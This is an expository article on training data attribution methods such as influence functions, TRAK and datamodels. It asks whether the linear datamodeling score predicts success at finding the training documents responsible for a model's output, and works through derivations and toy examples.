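# Whether high linear datamodeling scores predict usefulness for finding responsible training documents

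## What attribution scores are and how they are tested

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led a machine learning model to produce a given output. For example, if a language model gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, or writes text that would help someone hurt people, a developer may want to find the documents responsible. The developer might want to delete or correct them, or only to learn where the output came from.

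Researchers have set up both kinds of case in the laboratory. In one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, half of the training examples about each chosen entity name the wrong entity. A model trained on them repeats the error, and the experimenters know which examples taught it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes a case of harmful behaviour. In 2025, Jaburi and colleagues used the library to trace emergent misalignment (broadly bad conduct that appears in a model after fine-tuning) to particular training data. Filtering out those data reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a purpose-built classifier of harmful text did, and in some cases more.

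An attribution method takes one output, the query, and gives every training example a score for its contribution to that output. Dozens of methods exist and they disagree, so researchers need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. It is less clear whether a method with a high LDS will also find the documents a developer wants. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the LDS as one of its two main tests, but says it is uncertain whether better prediction of retrained models brings better results on practical tasks.

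### The effect a score estimates

Most attribution scores estimate a leave-one-out effect. Train a model on all the data and record some number f that describes the query, such as the log-probability of the answer. Then delete one training example z, train again from scratch, and record f once more:

leave-one-out effect of z = f(trained on everything) − f(trained on everything except z)

A positive value means that z increased the output. Bae and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the meaning of the sign depends on the paper. Investigators can choose f, and for classifiers a common choice is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), because it is closer than the loss to a sum of contributions from individual examples.

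Nobody computes this effect directly for a large dataset, because that would take one training run per example. Even when those runs are feasible, the effect is hard to measure. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the random starting point or the order of the batches differs, and Bae and colleagues cite earlier findings that this variation often obscures the effect of deleting one example. Deleting one document may also change nothing if nine others give the same wrong date, so a responsible document is best defined as one whose removal, alone or together with others, would change the output.

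### How the methods compute a score

Datamodels are the brute-force approach. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced them in 2022, train a great many models on random subsets of the data and note, for each model, which examples were in its training set and what it output for the query. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the membership list. With 1(Sⱼ) for the list of ones and zeros that marks the members of subset Sⱼ, the fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

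(1/m) Σⱼ ( β · 1(Sⱼ) − f(query; trained on Sⱼ) )² + λ‖β‖₁

Each training example has one coefficient, which is its score. The last term drives most coefficients to zero, which fits the finding that a given output tends to depend on few examples. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats datamodels as a kind of oracle that is accurate but usually requires too much compute to be practical. The paper's datamodels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were fitted on as many as 300,000 models.

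Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, need no retraining. Suppose training has reached the parameters that minimise the average loss over N examples, and give example z a slightly different weight. Calculus then tells how far the minimum moves, and the chain rule turns that movement into a change in the query output. Extending the result from a slight change of weight to full deletion gives

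change in f(query) when z is removed ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the training gradient, the rate at which z's loss changes with each parameter, and ∇f(query) is the corresponding gradient of the query output. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse gives more weight to flat directions, where a small change to the loss moves the minimum a long way, and less weight to steep ones. The minus sign in front converts the change in output when z is removed into z's contribution. The derivation assumes that a unique best set of parameters exists and that training found it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so people use the final parameters of an ordinary training run and treat the result as an approximation.

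The Hessian is also enormous, with more than 10¹⁶ entries for a model of 120 million parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it with a separate block for each layer, builds each block from two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues applied this approximation to influence functions for language models in 2023, and "EK-FAC" in the attribution literature usually means influence functions computed this way.

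TRAK reaches a similar formula by another road. Park and colleagues first replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, which reduces the problem to logistic regression with gradients as inputs. Next they multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks millions of coordinates to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products. A known formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression then supplies the score. With φ for a shrunken gradient, Φ for the table of all of them and pᵢ for the probability the model gives to the correct label of example i, the score of example i is

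φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) · (1 − pᵢ)

The last factor brings the score close to zero for examples that the model already predicts with near certainty. The fourth step averages the components over several models, each trained on its own random subset. The fifth sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues choose the cut-off for CIFAR-10 that gives the highest LDS on the models already trained, so TRAK is partly tuned on the measure they use to judge it.

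TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), ignores curvature. It takes several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies the query gradient by the training gradient at each, weights the product by the learning rate at that moment, and adds up:

Σₖ ηₖ · ∇f(query; θₖ) · ∇L(z; θₖ)

If f is the query's loss, the sum is large when training steps on z would also have lowered that loss. The single-checkpoint version is called Grad-Dot. Grad-Cos also divides by the lengths of the gradients.

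TrackStar (Chang and colleagues, 2024) was built for very large training sets. According to Quirke and colleagues, it estimates curvature from the gradients themselves (using the empirical Fisher matrix), rescales the gradients using statistics that the optimiser keeps, and compresses them by projection. It also scales gradients to unit length so that a document cannot rank high just because its gradient is large.

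SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, accounts for the course of training rather than only its end. Differentiating through every update step would show how a change in one example's weight affects the final parameters, but it would require storing every intermediate state. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments, three in most of their experiments, and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. Six saved checkpoints are then enough. With one segment, the formula is approximately an influence function. With two, it can score a document from a first stage of training for its effect on the model after a second stage, which ordinary influence functions cannot do. SOURCE needs more computation because it repeats the EK-FAC work at each checkpoint.

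Some simpler procedures need much less computation than these methods. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Text embeddings compare meaning instead. A separate, ready-made encoder turns each text into a vector, and documents are ranked by how close their vectors are to the query's. Neither procedure uses the model under study, so both return the same ranking whatever that model learned. Representation similarity uses the model only to compute late-layer activations for the query and each training example, then ranks the examples by how close their activations are to the query's. Bae and colleagues point out that none of these procedures accounts for what would happen if a document were absent, or identifies documents that made the output less likely.

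### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues defined the LDS in the paper that introduced TRAK. They reasoned that good attribution scores should predict what happens when the training set changes.

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. They drew 100, each containing half the data.
2. Train models from scratch on each subset, and record the query output f. They trained five models per subset and averaged, because of the variation between runs.
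3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and recorded outputs. This correlation compares only the two orderings: 1 means that they are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, −1 that one is the reverse of the other.
5. Repeat for many queries, 2,000 in their case, and average.

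In this invented example, a model trained on four documents wrongly gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened. Documents A and B state the wrong year, C describes the bridge without a date, and D gives the right year. An attribution method has scored them A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = −2. There are six ways to choose half of the documents, so retraining the model on each half is feasible.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Probability of "1931" after retraining | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
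|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 62% | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 48% | 3 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 51% | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 3 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 0 |
| B, D | 1 | 5 | 12% | 6 | 1 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | 15% | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4. For n items without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. If the correlation for a second query were 0.314, the LDS over the two queries would be their mean, 0.6.

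No set of scores for these four documents could have produced a linear datamodeling score of 1. In the retrained models, {B, C} beats {A, C}, which requires B to score above A. Similarly, {A, D} beats {C, D}, which requires A to score above C, and {C, D} beats {B, D}, which requires C to score above B. No four numbers satisfy all three conditions. Even a datamodel fitted to these six outcomes by least squares (without the penalty term) gives A = 37, B = 24.5, C = 19 and D = −4.5, which puts the subsets in the same order as before and so gets the same 0.886. The documents interact, and a sum of their individual scores cannot represent that. Park and colleagues make the general point that when the output is far from a linear function of the training examples, there is a limit to how well any method that adds up scores can do.

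Subtracting 5 from every score in this example lowers A to 0 and makes B and C negative, but each subset's sum falls by exactly 10, so the ranks don't change. Multiplying every score by a positive number also leaves the ranks unchanged. A high LDS is therefore evidence that the scores order subsets of one size well, but not that any individual score has the right magnitude or sign.

Scores in real experiments are mostly far below that of the toy case. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report 0.271 for TRAK computed from 20 models, 0.199 for datamodels fitted on 5,000 models, and 0.056 for TracIn. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and found average scores over 50 queries of 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. In the same test, MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the whole training run, scored 0.983. MAGIC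 has to run the training itself and save the intermediate states needed to work backwards, so it can't be used on a finished model whose training nobody can repeat. Among methods that work from a handful of checkpoints, 0.3 or 0.4 can therefore count as a high LDS.

### Three practical tasks and their measures

The first task is to change a behaviour by removing data. To test a method on this task, researchers delete the training examples it ranks highest for a query, retrain, and measure how far the output moves. For classifiers, the result is often a count of flipped predictions. Bae and colleagues took 100 test images or texts that the model had classified correctly, removed increasing numbers of the top-ranked training examples for each, and reported what fraction the retrained models got wrong. For a language model, the measure might be the drop in accuracy on a set of facts, or in how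 often some bad behaviour appears. This removal test resembles the LDS, since both retrain on altered data, but the LDS removes examples at random, usually half of them at a time, whereas the removal test removes only a few top-ranked ones.

Finding bad training examples is a different task, because there may be no particular output to start from. To test a method, experimenters corrupt part of a clean dataset by flipping labels or by planting poisoned examples meant to give the model a hidden fault. The method then has to rank the corrupted examples above the clean ones. For flipped labels, the usual ranking is by self-influence, the score an example receives when it is itself the query. A mislabelled picture gets little support from the rest of the data, so the model's output on it should depend unusually heavily on that picture having been in the training set. One measure of success is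 the detection rate, the share of corrupted examples found after inspecting, say, the top tenth of the list. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library with a benchmark, uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for flipped labels. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures also work for poisoned examples, though an investigator who has already seen the faulty output can use that as the query instead of each example itself.

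Fact tracing, the third task, starts from a factual statement by the model and looks for its sources. The targets are supporting documents, which state or entail the fact. A supporting document may not be responsible for the model's statement, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Experimenters still treat supporting documents as the correct answers because they can label them without retraining a model.

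Two common measures are recall and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Recall is the share of known targets that appear near the top of the ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off equal to the number of targets, so if 50 documents support a fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top 50. MRR is one divided by the rank of the first target, averaged over queries. If the first targets for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. A method can therefore have an excellent MRR while missing most of the targets, as long as it ranks one of them first.

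It is hard to know which documents taught a model a given fact. FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues (2022), fine-tunes a language model on about 1.5 million short encyclopaedia extracts, each labelled with the facts it expresses. It uses only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards as queries. The method then ranks the extracts that express the fact against 300 distractors, which is easier than searching the whole collection. The model may still have inferred the fact from extracts without the label. Yu and colleagues make this less likely by fine-tuning on documents about made-up functions and sorting rules, which the model cannot have met in its earlier training. *DATE-LM* plants wrong answers for the same reason, and keeps only the queries that the model answers with the planted error in all five test runs.

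### What the LDS costs

Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets of each dataset and repeated training on each subset as many times as was practical. They trained 500 models for each language task (five per subset), 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for small regression problems. To reduce the computation, they used about a tenth of the MNIST images of handwritten digits and capped the text classification datasets at 51,200 examples. Their models had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. Quirke and colleagues needed 400 training runs for their GPT-2 figures.

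The random subsets used for the linear datamodeling score do not depend on any attribution method, so the same retrained models can be used to test every method on every query. Deng and colleagues publish theirs so that others need not repeat the training. A removal test cannot reuse models this way, because each method picks different examples to delete for each query. Bae and colleagues say theirs takes up to 1,800 retrainings per method, although they avoid some by stopping once a prediction has flipped.

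Even so, someone must first build the bank of retrained models, which for a large language model would take hundreds of training runs when developers can barely afford one. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write that the cost "limits evaluation to small scales". By correcting statistically for the noise between runs, they match the accuracy of the usual five-run procedure with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings, but a fifth of 500 is still 100, and the largest model they test is GPT-2. For models too big to retrain many times, Quirke and colleagues offer recall and MRR on synthetic facts as a substitute. Someone who picks EK-FAC or TrackStar for a model with billions of parameters because of the method's LDS is therefore relying on a score from a much smaller model, usually one that the experimenters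 fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch.

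## Three views of what an attribution score should be judged by

Whether to rely on an LDS in this way depends on what attribution scores are for, and researchers disagree about that. Park and colleagues and others who develop retraining tests judge a method by how well it predicts what a model would do after training on different data (the retraining view). People who build benchmarks around practical uses judge it by whether it finds the documents a user is looking for (the task view). The third view is that text which supports a claim and text which caused a model to make it are different targets, so nobody should expect one score to cover both (the two-target view). Park and colleagues hold this view as well as the retraining view, and the two are compatible.

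### The retraining view

Park and colleagues write that an attribution method is "useful insofar as it can make accurate counterfactual predictions", meaning predictions of what the model would output if it had trained on a different part of the data. The reasoning is that "this document contributed to that output" is a causal claim, which implies something about what the model would output without the document. Scores that measure contribution should therefore predict the effect of removing documents. Vary and colleagues similarly describe attribution methods as attempts to approximate the causal effect of training data.

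Park and colleagues then criticize the alternatives. One popular test is to check whether the top-ranked examples look relevant. They accept this as a sanity check but consider it subjective, because a training image can resemble another image without having influenced the model's output on it. In their experiment with CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions, the nearest training example to one captioned image by the model's own embeddings was a polar bear, which TRAK gave a negative score. Retraining can settle which ranking is right when inspection can't. Over 100 image-caption pairs, deleting the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 for deleting the 400 nearest neighbours.

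Another option is to compute true leave-one-out effects for a small model and compare the scores with those. This takes a lot of compute, and noise between training runs makes the true effects barely reproducible. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) trained a small network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, measured the effect of deleting each image, and repeated the measurements from other random starting points. The effects from different starting points had an average correlation of 0.04. Only 19% of the images in the most influential tenth on one run were also in the top tenth on another, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The task is so easy that one image can hardly matter, but the same is usually true of one document in a large training set.

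K and Søgaard also note that leave-one-out testing makes redundant examples look unimportant. The LDS handles these better, since about a quarter of random half-sized subsets lack both members of any given redundant pair. Bae and colleagues likewise abandon leave-one-out effects as their ground truth, for computational and conceptual reasons.

That leaves practical tasks, such as finding mislabelled data. Park and colleagues agree that these can be a useful proxy, but worry that the results depend too much on the task to be compared across settings. Some of the best support for this worry comes from Yu and colleagues, who build task benchmarks. They point out that BM25 performs better than influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks and worse on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why. The LDS, by contrast, has the same definition for an image classifier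 and a language model, and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which documents count as correct.

Supporters of the retraining view also argue that a method that predicts well will be useful in practice. If it can predict the effect of any change to the training set, people can use it to search for a change with the effect they want. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this for CIFAR-10 and found, for about half of the test images, fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data) whose removal makes the model misclassify the test image. They also used the same datamodel coefficients to find training images similar to a given test image and to detect overlap between the training and test sets.

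*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) makes a similar case for mislabelled data. It replaces leave-one-out retraining with a related target, which is how the model responds to a change in one example's weight while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Inspecting handwritten digits in order of their self-influence under this target uncovered over 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first 20% of the data. The baseline was inspection in random order, which is easy to beat. The result suggests that a target resembling retraining carries information about bad labels, but it is much weaker evidence that a method which matches the target more closely will find more of them.

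The retraining view also makes two assumptions that a user may not share. One is that documents' contributions add up, although documents can interact, as they did in the bridge example. Park and colleagues accept this assumption because nearly all attribution methods make it. But *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two different relationships between data and output can give every example the same individual score, and a test of summed scores can't distinguish them.

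The other commitment is to averages over training runs. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes what a learning procedure tends to produce from a dataset, rather than one particular trained model. The LDS also averages over training runs. Park and colleagues defend this by arguing that the data cannot explain a difference between two models trained on the same data. A developer with one deployed model and one bad output might reply that they need to explain that output. This objection is weaker if the developer intends to delete data and retrain, because the new run will have its own randomness. K and Søgaard make this argument for using expected scores when the aim is to remove an unwanted bias.

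### The task view

After finding that leave-one-out effects were unstable, K and Søgaard proposed judging methods by whether they detect poisoned examples, rather than by a better retraining test. An experimenter who plants the poison knows which examples are bad. Their proposal came two years before the LDS, but later benchmark builders reason in much the same way.

The main premise is that users of attribution need particular documents. Someone cleaning a dataset needs a list of examples to delete, and someone checking a factual claim needs a passage to read. *DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues, therefore calls leave-one-out evaluation, in which it includes the LDS, "insufficient" for measuring how useful a method is in a specific application. It presents tests on applications as a complement to retraining tests, so it does not claim that the LDS measures nothing of value.

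Comparing attribution methods by LDS doesn't help a user decide whether to use attribution at all. *DATE-LM* tests ways of choosing text for further training of a language model with a billion parameters. At the later of two training stages, text chosen by gradient similarity gave an average accuracy of 50.26% on seven standard tests, against 49.83% for random text. BM25 also gave 50.26%, and a ready-made classifier that rates the educational value of web pages gave 50.63%. Gradient similarity took eleven times as much computation as random selection, while BM25 added practically none. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that the extra computation brought little benefit.

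Holders of the task view can cite an experiment in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) as evidence that a method can agree closely with retraining and still miss the responsible documents. Researchers planted 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training set with influence functions. Only two of the 20 appeared among the top 190. To check whether a poor approximation was to blame, they also measured leave-one-out effects directly, by retraining without each poisoned image and without some of the images that influence functions had ranked highest and lowest. Many poisoned images had effects nearly as low as those of clean ones. The researchers concluded that even a more precise estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not have found the poison.

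This is good evidence that leave-one-out effects are a poor guide to poisoned data. They probably fail because the other 19 poisoned images keep the attack working when one is removed. The evidence doesn't apply directly to the LDS, which removes half the data at a time and so varies how many of the 20 are present. If the attack weakens steadily as poisoned images are removed, a datamodel fitted to random subsets could give each of them a high score.

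The remaining premise is that retraining tests take too much compute at the model sizes where the tasks arise. Yu and colleagues call scores on random subsets "proxy metrics". Their benchmark, CATT, uses a four-billion-parameter model, and *DATE-LM* goes up to eight billion. Even if the LDS predicted usefulness perfectly in a model the size of GPT-2, someone would still have to show that methods rank in the same order in models thirty or sixty times larger.

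Yu and colleagues also want a test that helps people improve methods. In their view, most research on attribution has gone into making approximations faster and more scalable, "without a clear connection to improving evaluation results". In CATT they can change one property of the training data at a time, such as the number of documents that teach each fact, and see where a method fails. This led them to a change in the loss function that improved several methods. A drop in LDS would have shown that a method had become worse at prediction, but not why.

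Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that every application needs its own experimental design, that many still involve some training, and that choices unrelated to attribution can decide the result. In their text-selection test, attribution methods did better or worse than random selection depending on a temperature setting, which controls how much randomness enters the selection. Park and colleagues complain of exactly this sensitivity to experimental details. To address it, *DATE-LM* applies the same selection procedure to every method. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner would still win under another procedure.

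The two camps disagree less than the word "proxy" suggests. Yu and colleagues define attribution much as Park and colleagues do, by what a model would do without particular training examples, and both groups report results from deleting examples and retraining. Jiao and colleagues use retraining to check that the examples their methods find affect the model, but they reject using a score on random subsets as a substitute for testing the application.

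### The two-target view

Park and colleagues give two examples of how a language model could learn an answer that no single document gives. In the first, a model correctly answers "Egypt" when asked which country has the largest pyramid. One document places the largest pyramid in Giza, and another describes Giza as a city in Egypt. Neither is a supporting document by itself, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to combine them. In the second, the model learns a pattern of language. It might call a person from Korea "Korean" because it has read that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian.

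A document can also support an answer without being responsible for it, if it states a fact that the model already knew. Supporting and responsible documents therefore overlap only partly, and which ones matter depends on the user's purpose. A reader who wants evidence for a claim needs a supporting document. Park and colleagues note that ordinary search may be able to find one, because the search doesn't have to depend on the model. A developer who wants the model to stop giving an answer needs the responsible documents, and finding those requires a method that accounts for what this model learned.

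Park and colleagues came to the distinction from two results for their method, TRAK. It was worse than BM25 at finding the labelled extracts in FTRACE-TREX, but deleting the extracts it chose and retraining the model lowered accuracy more than deleting the labelled ones. They acknowledge that the labels may contain errors, but doubt that errors explain so large a difference.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measure attribution and influence separately. They use "attribution" for finding text that entails a fact and "influence" for finding text that affects the model's prediction. They measure attribution with MRR and recall. Measuring influence would require something like the LDS, which they consider intractable for full-scale pretraining, so they take the finished model, train it for one more step on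 a single retrieved document, and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The tail-patch score is the average change over the top ten documents for each query. BM25 did better than TrackStar on attribution but worse on the tail-patch score.

The tail-patch score measures the effect of training on a document once more at the end, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it. The score may also favour gradient methods, because the product of two gradients is a first-order estimate of how one training step on a document affects the query, which is close to what the score measures. The test still separates the two targets, but it is a weaker check of responsibility than deletion and retraining.

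Research on how language models learn gives independent reasons to expect a mismatch. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that removed all direct examples of something from the training data. In one, models still learned to accept phrases such as "a beautiful five days" because related constructions remained. In others, removing or anonymising mentions of an entity did suppress the learning of facts about it. The overlap between the documents that state something and the documents a model learned it from therefore seems to depend on what the model is learning.

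Sindlinger and colleagues try to control for this before they test any attribution method. They split a corpus into the sentences that contain some property and the rest, then train one model on everything and another on the rest alone. The property might be a fact, or a grammatical pattern such as the choice between "himself" and "herself". They count the property as learned from the separated sentences if the full model prefers the correct form to every alternative and the other model does not. They then test whether influence functions find those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant to the query, but many did not contain the property. The check shows that the separated sentences were responsible as a group, but an individual sentence may still have made no difference.

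Chang and colleagues also found that influential documents and entailing documents became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. If that trend continues beyond eight billion parameters, the size of their largest model, the distinction between the two kinds of document will matter less in practice than it does in small experiments.

Someone can hold both the retraining view and the two-target view by treating the LDS as a test only of how well a method finds responsible documents. A method with a high LDS could then lose to BM25 at fact tracing and still be good at finding responsible documents. This argument could excuse every bad result, so it holds only if the method's choices pass some test of responsibility, as TRAK's did when Park and colleagues deleted them. It would have failed if deleting BM25's choices had changed the model more.

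The task view is harder to combine with the two-target view when a benchmark treats supporting documents as the correct answers. CATT and *DATE-LM* bring the two targets closer together by planting invented or false facts. The targets still differ because documents that don't mention the fact may have taught the model how to phrase the answer.

### Disagreements that experiments can settle

Some of this dispute is about what people want from attribution, and no experiment will resolve that. Four points are factual.

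- Is the LDS sensitive to the top of the ranking? K and Søgaard note that people usually care most about the highly influential examples. The LDS adds up scores over half the training set, so the few documents a user would read may contribute little to each sum. The reply open to the retraining view is that an output tends to depend on few examples, in which case those few should largely decide the sums.
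- Can researchers measure it reliably? Vary and colleagues show that noise between training runs and a limited number of subsets both bias the usual estimate. Two published scores may therefore differ partly because one team could afford more retraining.
- Does it forecast success on each task? The answer may be yes for one task and no for another. The two-target view leads one to expect better forecasts for removing data, which is close to what the LDS measures, than for finding text that states a fact. A clean test has to measure the LDS and the task on the same model.
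- Do the tests put methods in the same order? Someone choosing a method could live with a weak correlation as long as the method with the best LDS was also the best at the task. But *DATE-LM* found no method that came first on every task, so a fixed ranking by LDS cannot pick the winner each time. It could do so only if the LDS ranking itself changed from one model and dataset to the next in step with the tasks.

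## What the score says about the documents at the top of the ranking

A developer investigating a bad output will probably read the top ten or twenty documents in a method's ranking. How much those documents matter to the linear datamodeling score (LDS) depends on how the effects of the training data are distributed, and in the simplest case this relationship is exact.

### When effects add up

Suppose that each training document adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else the model trains on. Call this amount wᵢ for document i. Training on a subset S then gives

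f(S) = c + Σ wᵢ (summed over the documents in S)

where c is a constant. An attribution method gives document i the score tᵢ, and its prediction g(S) is the sum of the scores in the subset. As in the definition by Park and colleagues, every subset contains the same fraction α of the n documents, and all subsets of that size are equally likely.

Let xᵢ be 1 if document i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Then

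Var(xᵢ) = α(1 − α)

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −α(1 − α) / (n − 1) for two different documents

The covariance is slightly negative because the size is fixed, so a document that gets in leaves one place fewer for the others. The predictions and the outputs are both weighted sums of the xᵢ, which gives

Cov(g, f) = Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ wⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

= α(1 − α) · [ Σᵢ tᵢwᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ tᵢwⱼ ]

= α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) · Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(wᵢ − w̄)

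where t̄ and w̄ are averages over the training set. Var(g) has the same form with t in both places, and Var(f) has it with w in both places. A Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the factor α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) cancels:

Corr(g, f) = Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √( Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² · Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)² )

This is the ordinary correlation between scores and true effects over the whole training set. With additive effects, it does not depend on the sampling fraction, so it is the same whether the subsets hold half of the data or 99% of it.

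The standard LDS uses Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's, but the two are close in practice. Vary and colleagues found that predictions and retrained outputs are roughly jointly Gaussian, in which case the Spearman correlation equals (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2). Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and amount of averaging, the two versions of the LDS differed by at most about 0.02.

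The fixed subset size also matters a little. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies subsets that include each example independently with some probability. The covariance between the inclusion of different documents is then zero, and the correlation becomes Σ tᵢwᵢ / √(Σ tᵢ² · Σ wᵢ²). This formula doesn't subtract any averages, so adding a constant to every score would change the correlation.

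### When a few documents matter most

In the formula for fixed-size subsets, each document's weight is proportional to the square of the difference between its effect and the average effect. A document with ten times the effect of another therefore gets about a hundred times the weight. This favours documents at the top of the ranking, but there may be far more than a hundred small effects for every large one, in which case the small effects would carry more weight in total.

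In an invented training set of 1,000 documents, five have an effect of 1, 498 have an effect of +0.1 and 497 have an effect of −0.1. The five contribute 5 × 1² = 5 to the sum of squares, and the other 995 contribute 995 × 0.1² = 9.95. A method that scores one of these groups exactly right and gives every document in the other a 0 has a correlation of roughly the square root of the correctly scored group's share of that sum.

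| Attribution scores | Correlation if the small effects are ±0.1 | Correlation if the small effects are ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the 995, zero for the five | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Right for the five, zero for the 995 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

With small effects of ±0.1, the method that misses all five important documents gets a much higher score. It ranks 498 documents above them, so a developer who read the top 400 would see none of the five. Deleting its top five documents would lower the output by 0.5, whereas deleting the five that matter would lower it by 5. Converted to rank correlations, the scores are about 0.80 for this method and 0.56 for the method that finds only the five. The second figure is rough because that method's predictions take only six different values.

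With small effects of ±0.01, the five documents account for about 98% of the sum of squares, so no method can get a high LDS without finding them. More generally, if the important documents account for a share s of the variation in effects (the sum of squares around the average), a method that scores them like average documents can't reach a correlation above √(1 − s). If s is 0.9, the limit is 0.32.

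Current methods often score low enough that they could be missing the important documents. SOURCE scored 0.387 in the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, and the square of 0.387 is about 0.15. If effects were additive, a method could get that score while treating the important documents as average, unless those documents accounted for more than 85% of the variation. The true threshold is somewhat lower because noise between training runs reduces measured scores.

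Real methods probably don't make errors only where they do the most harm, as the method in the example does, but their errors could still be partly concentrated there. For example, TRAK gives a score near zero to a document that the model has memorised, even if the model learned the answer from it.

Some evidence suggests that much of the LDS comes from large scores in practice. TRAK gets its best LDS with small scores set to zero. *Daunce* (2025), which introduces an attribution method based on uncertainty estimates, applies a threshold to its own scores and to those of every method it compares. If the LDS came mostly from thousands of accurately estimated small effects, discarding them would lower it, so the practice suggests that the small scores are mostly noise. However, hundreds or thousands of scores can still survive a threshold, which is more documents than anyone would read.

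*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution cheaper for large models, tests the top of the ranking more directly. It measures both the LDS and a version of the tail-patch score, in which the model trains for one more step on a single batch of the top-ranked examples. The tail-patch score rose almost linearly with the LDS across methods, and the paper concludes that methods that rank examples well overall also rank the top ones well. The exception was representation similarity, which doesn't use gradients. Since the tail-patch score may favour gradient methods, the agreement may partly reflect what those methods have in common. The result therefore gives some assurance when choosing between two gradient methods, but not when choosing between a gradient method and a simpler one.

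### When documents can replace each other

The calculation so far assumes that the documents' effects add up. Suppose instead that ten documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. The model fails to learn the fact only if all ten are missing. A random half of the data omits each document with probability 1/2, so it omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the usual 100 random halves (64 for image-generating diffusion models). The chance that at least one of 100 subsets omits all ten documents is about 9%. *Daunce* uses 2,000 subsets, which raises the chance to 86%, but only about two subsets are expected to omit all ten, and two out of 2,000 hardly affect a rank correlation.

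Even with unlimited subsets, additive scores would underestimate the effect of removing all ten documents that contain this fact. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear datamodel gives each example its average effect over random subsets, and that its remaining error comes entirely from interactions between two or more examples. A copy of the fact changes the output only when the other nine are absent, so if knowing the fact adds 1 to the output, each copy's average effect is 1/512. The ten average effects sum to about 0.02, but removing all ten documents lowers the output by 1. Saunshi and colleagues note that such errors can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

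For k interchangeable copies, the same theorem gives k / (2ᵏ − 1) as the share of the variation that additive scores can explain.

| Interchangeable copies | Chance that a random half omits all of them | Expected number among 100 subsets | Largest share of the variation that additive scores can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | 67% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 16% |
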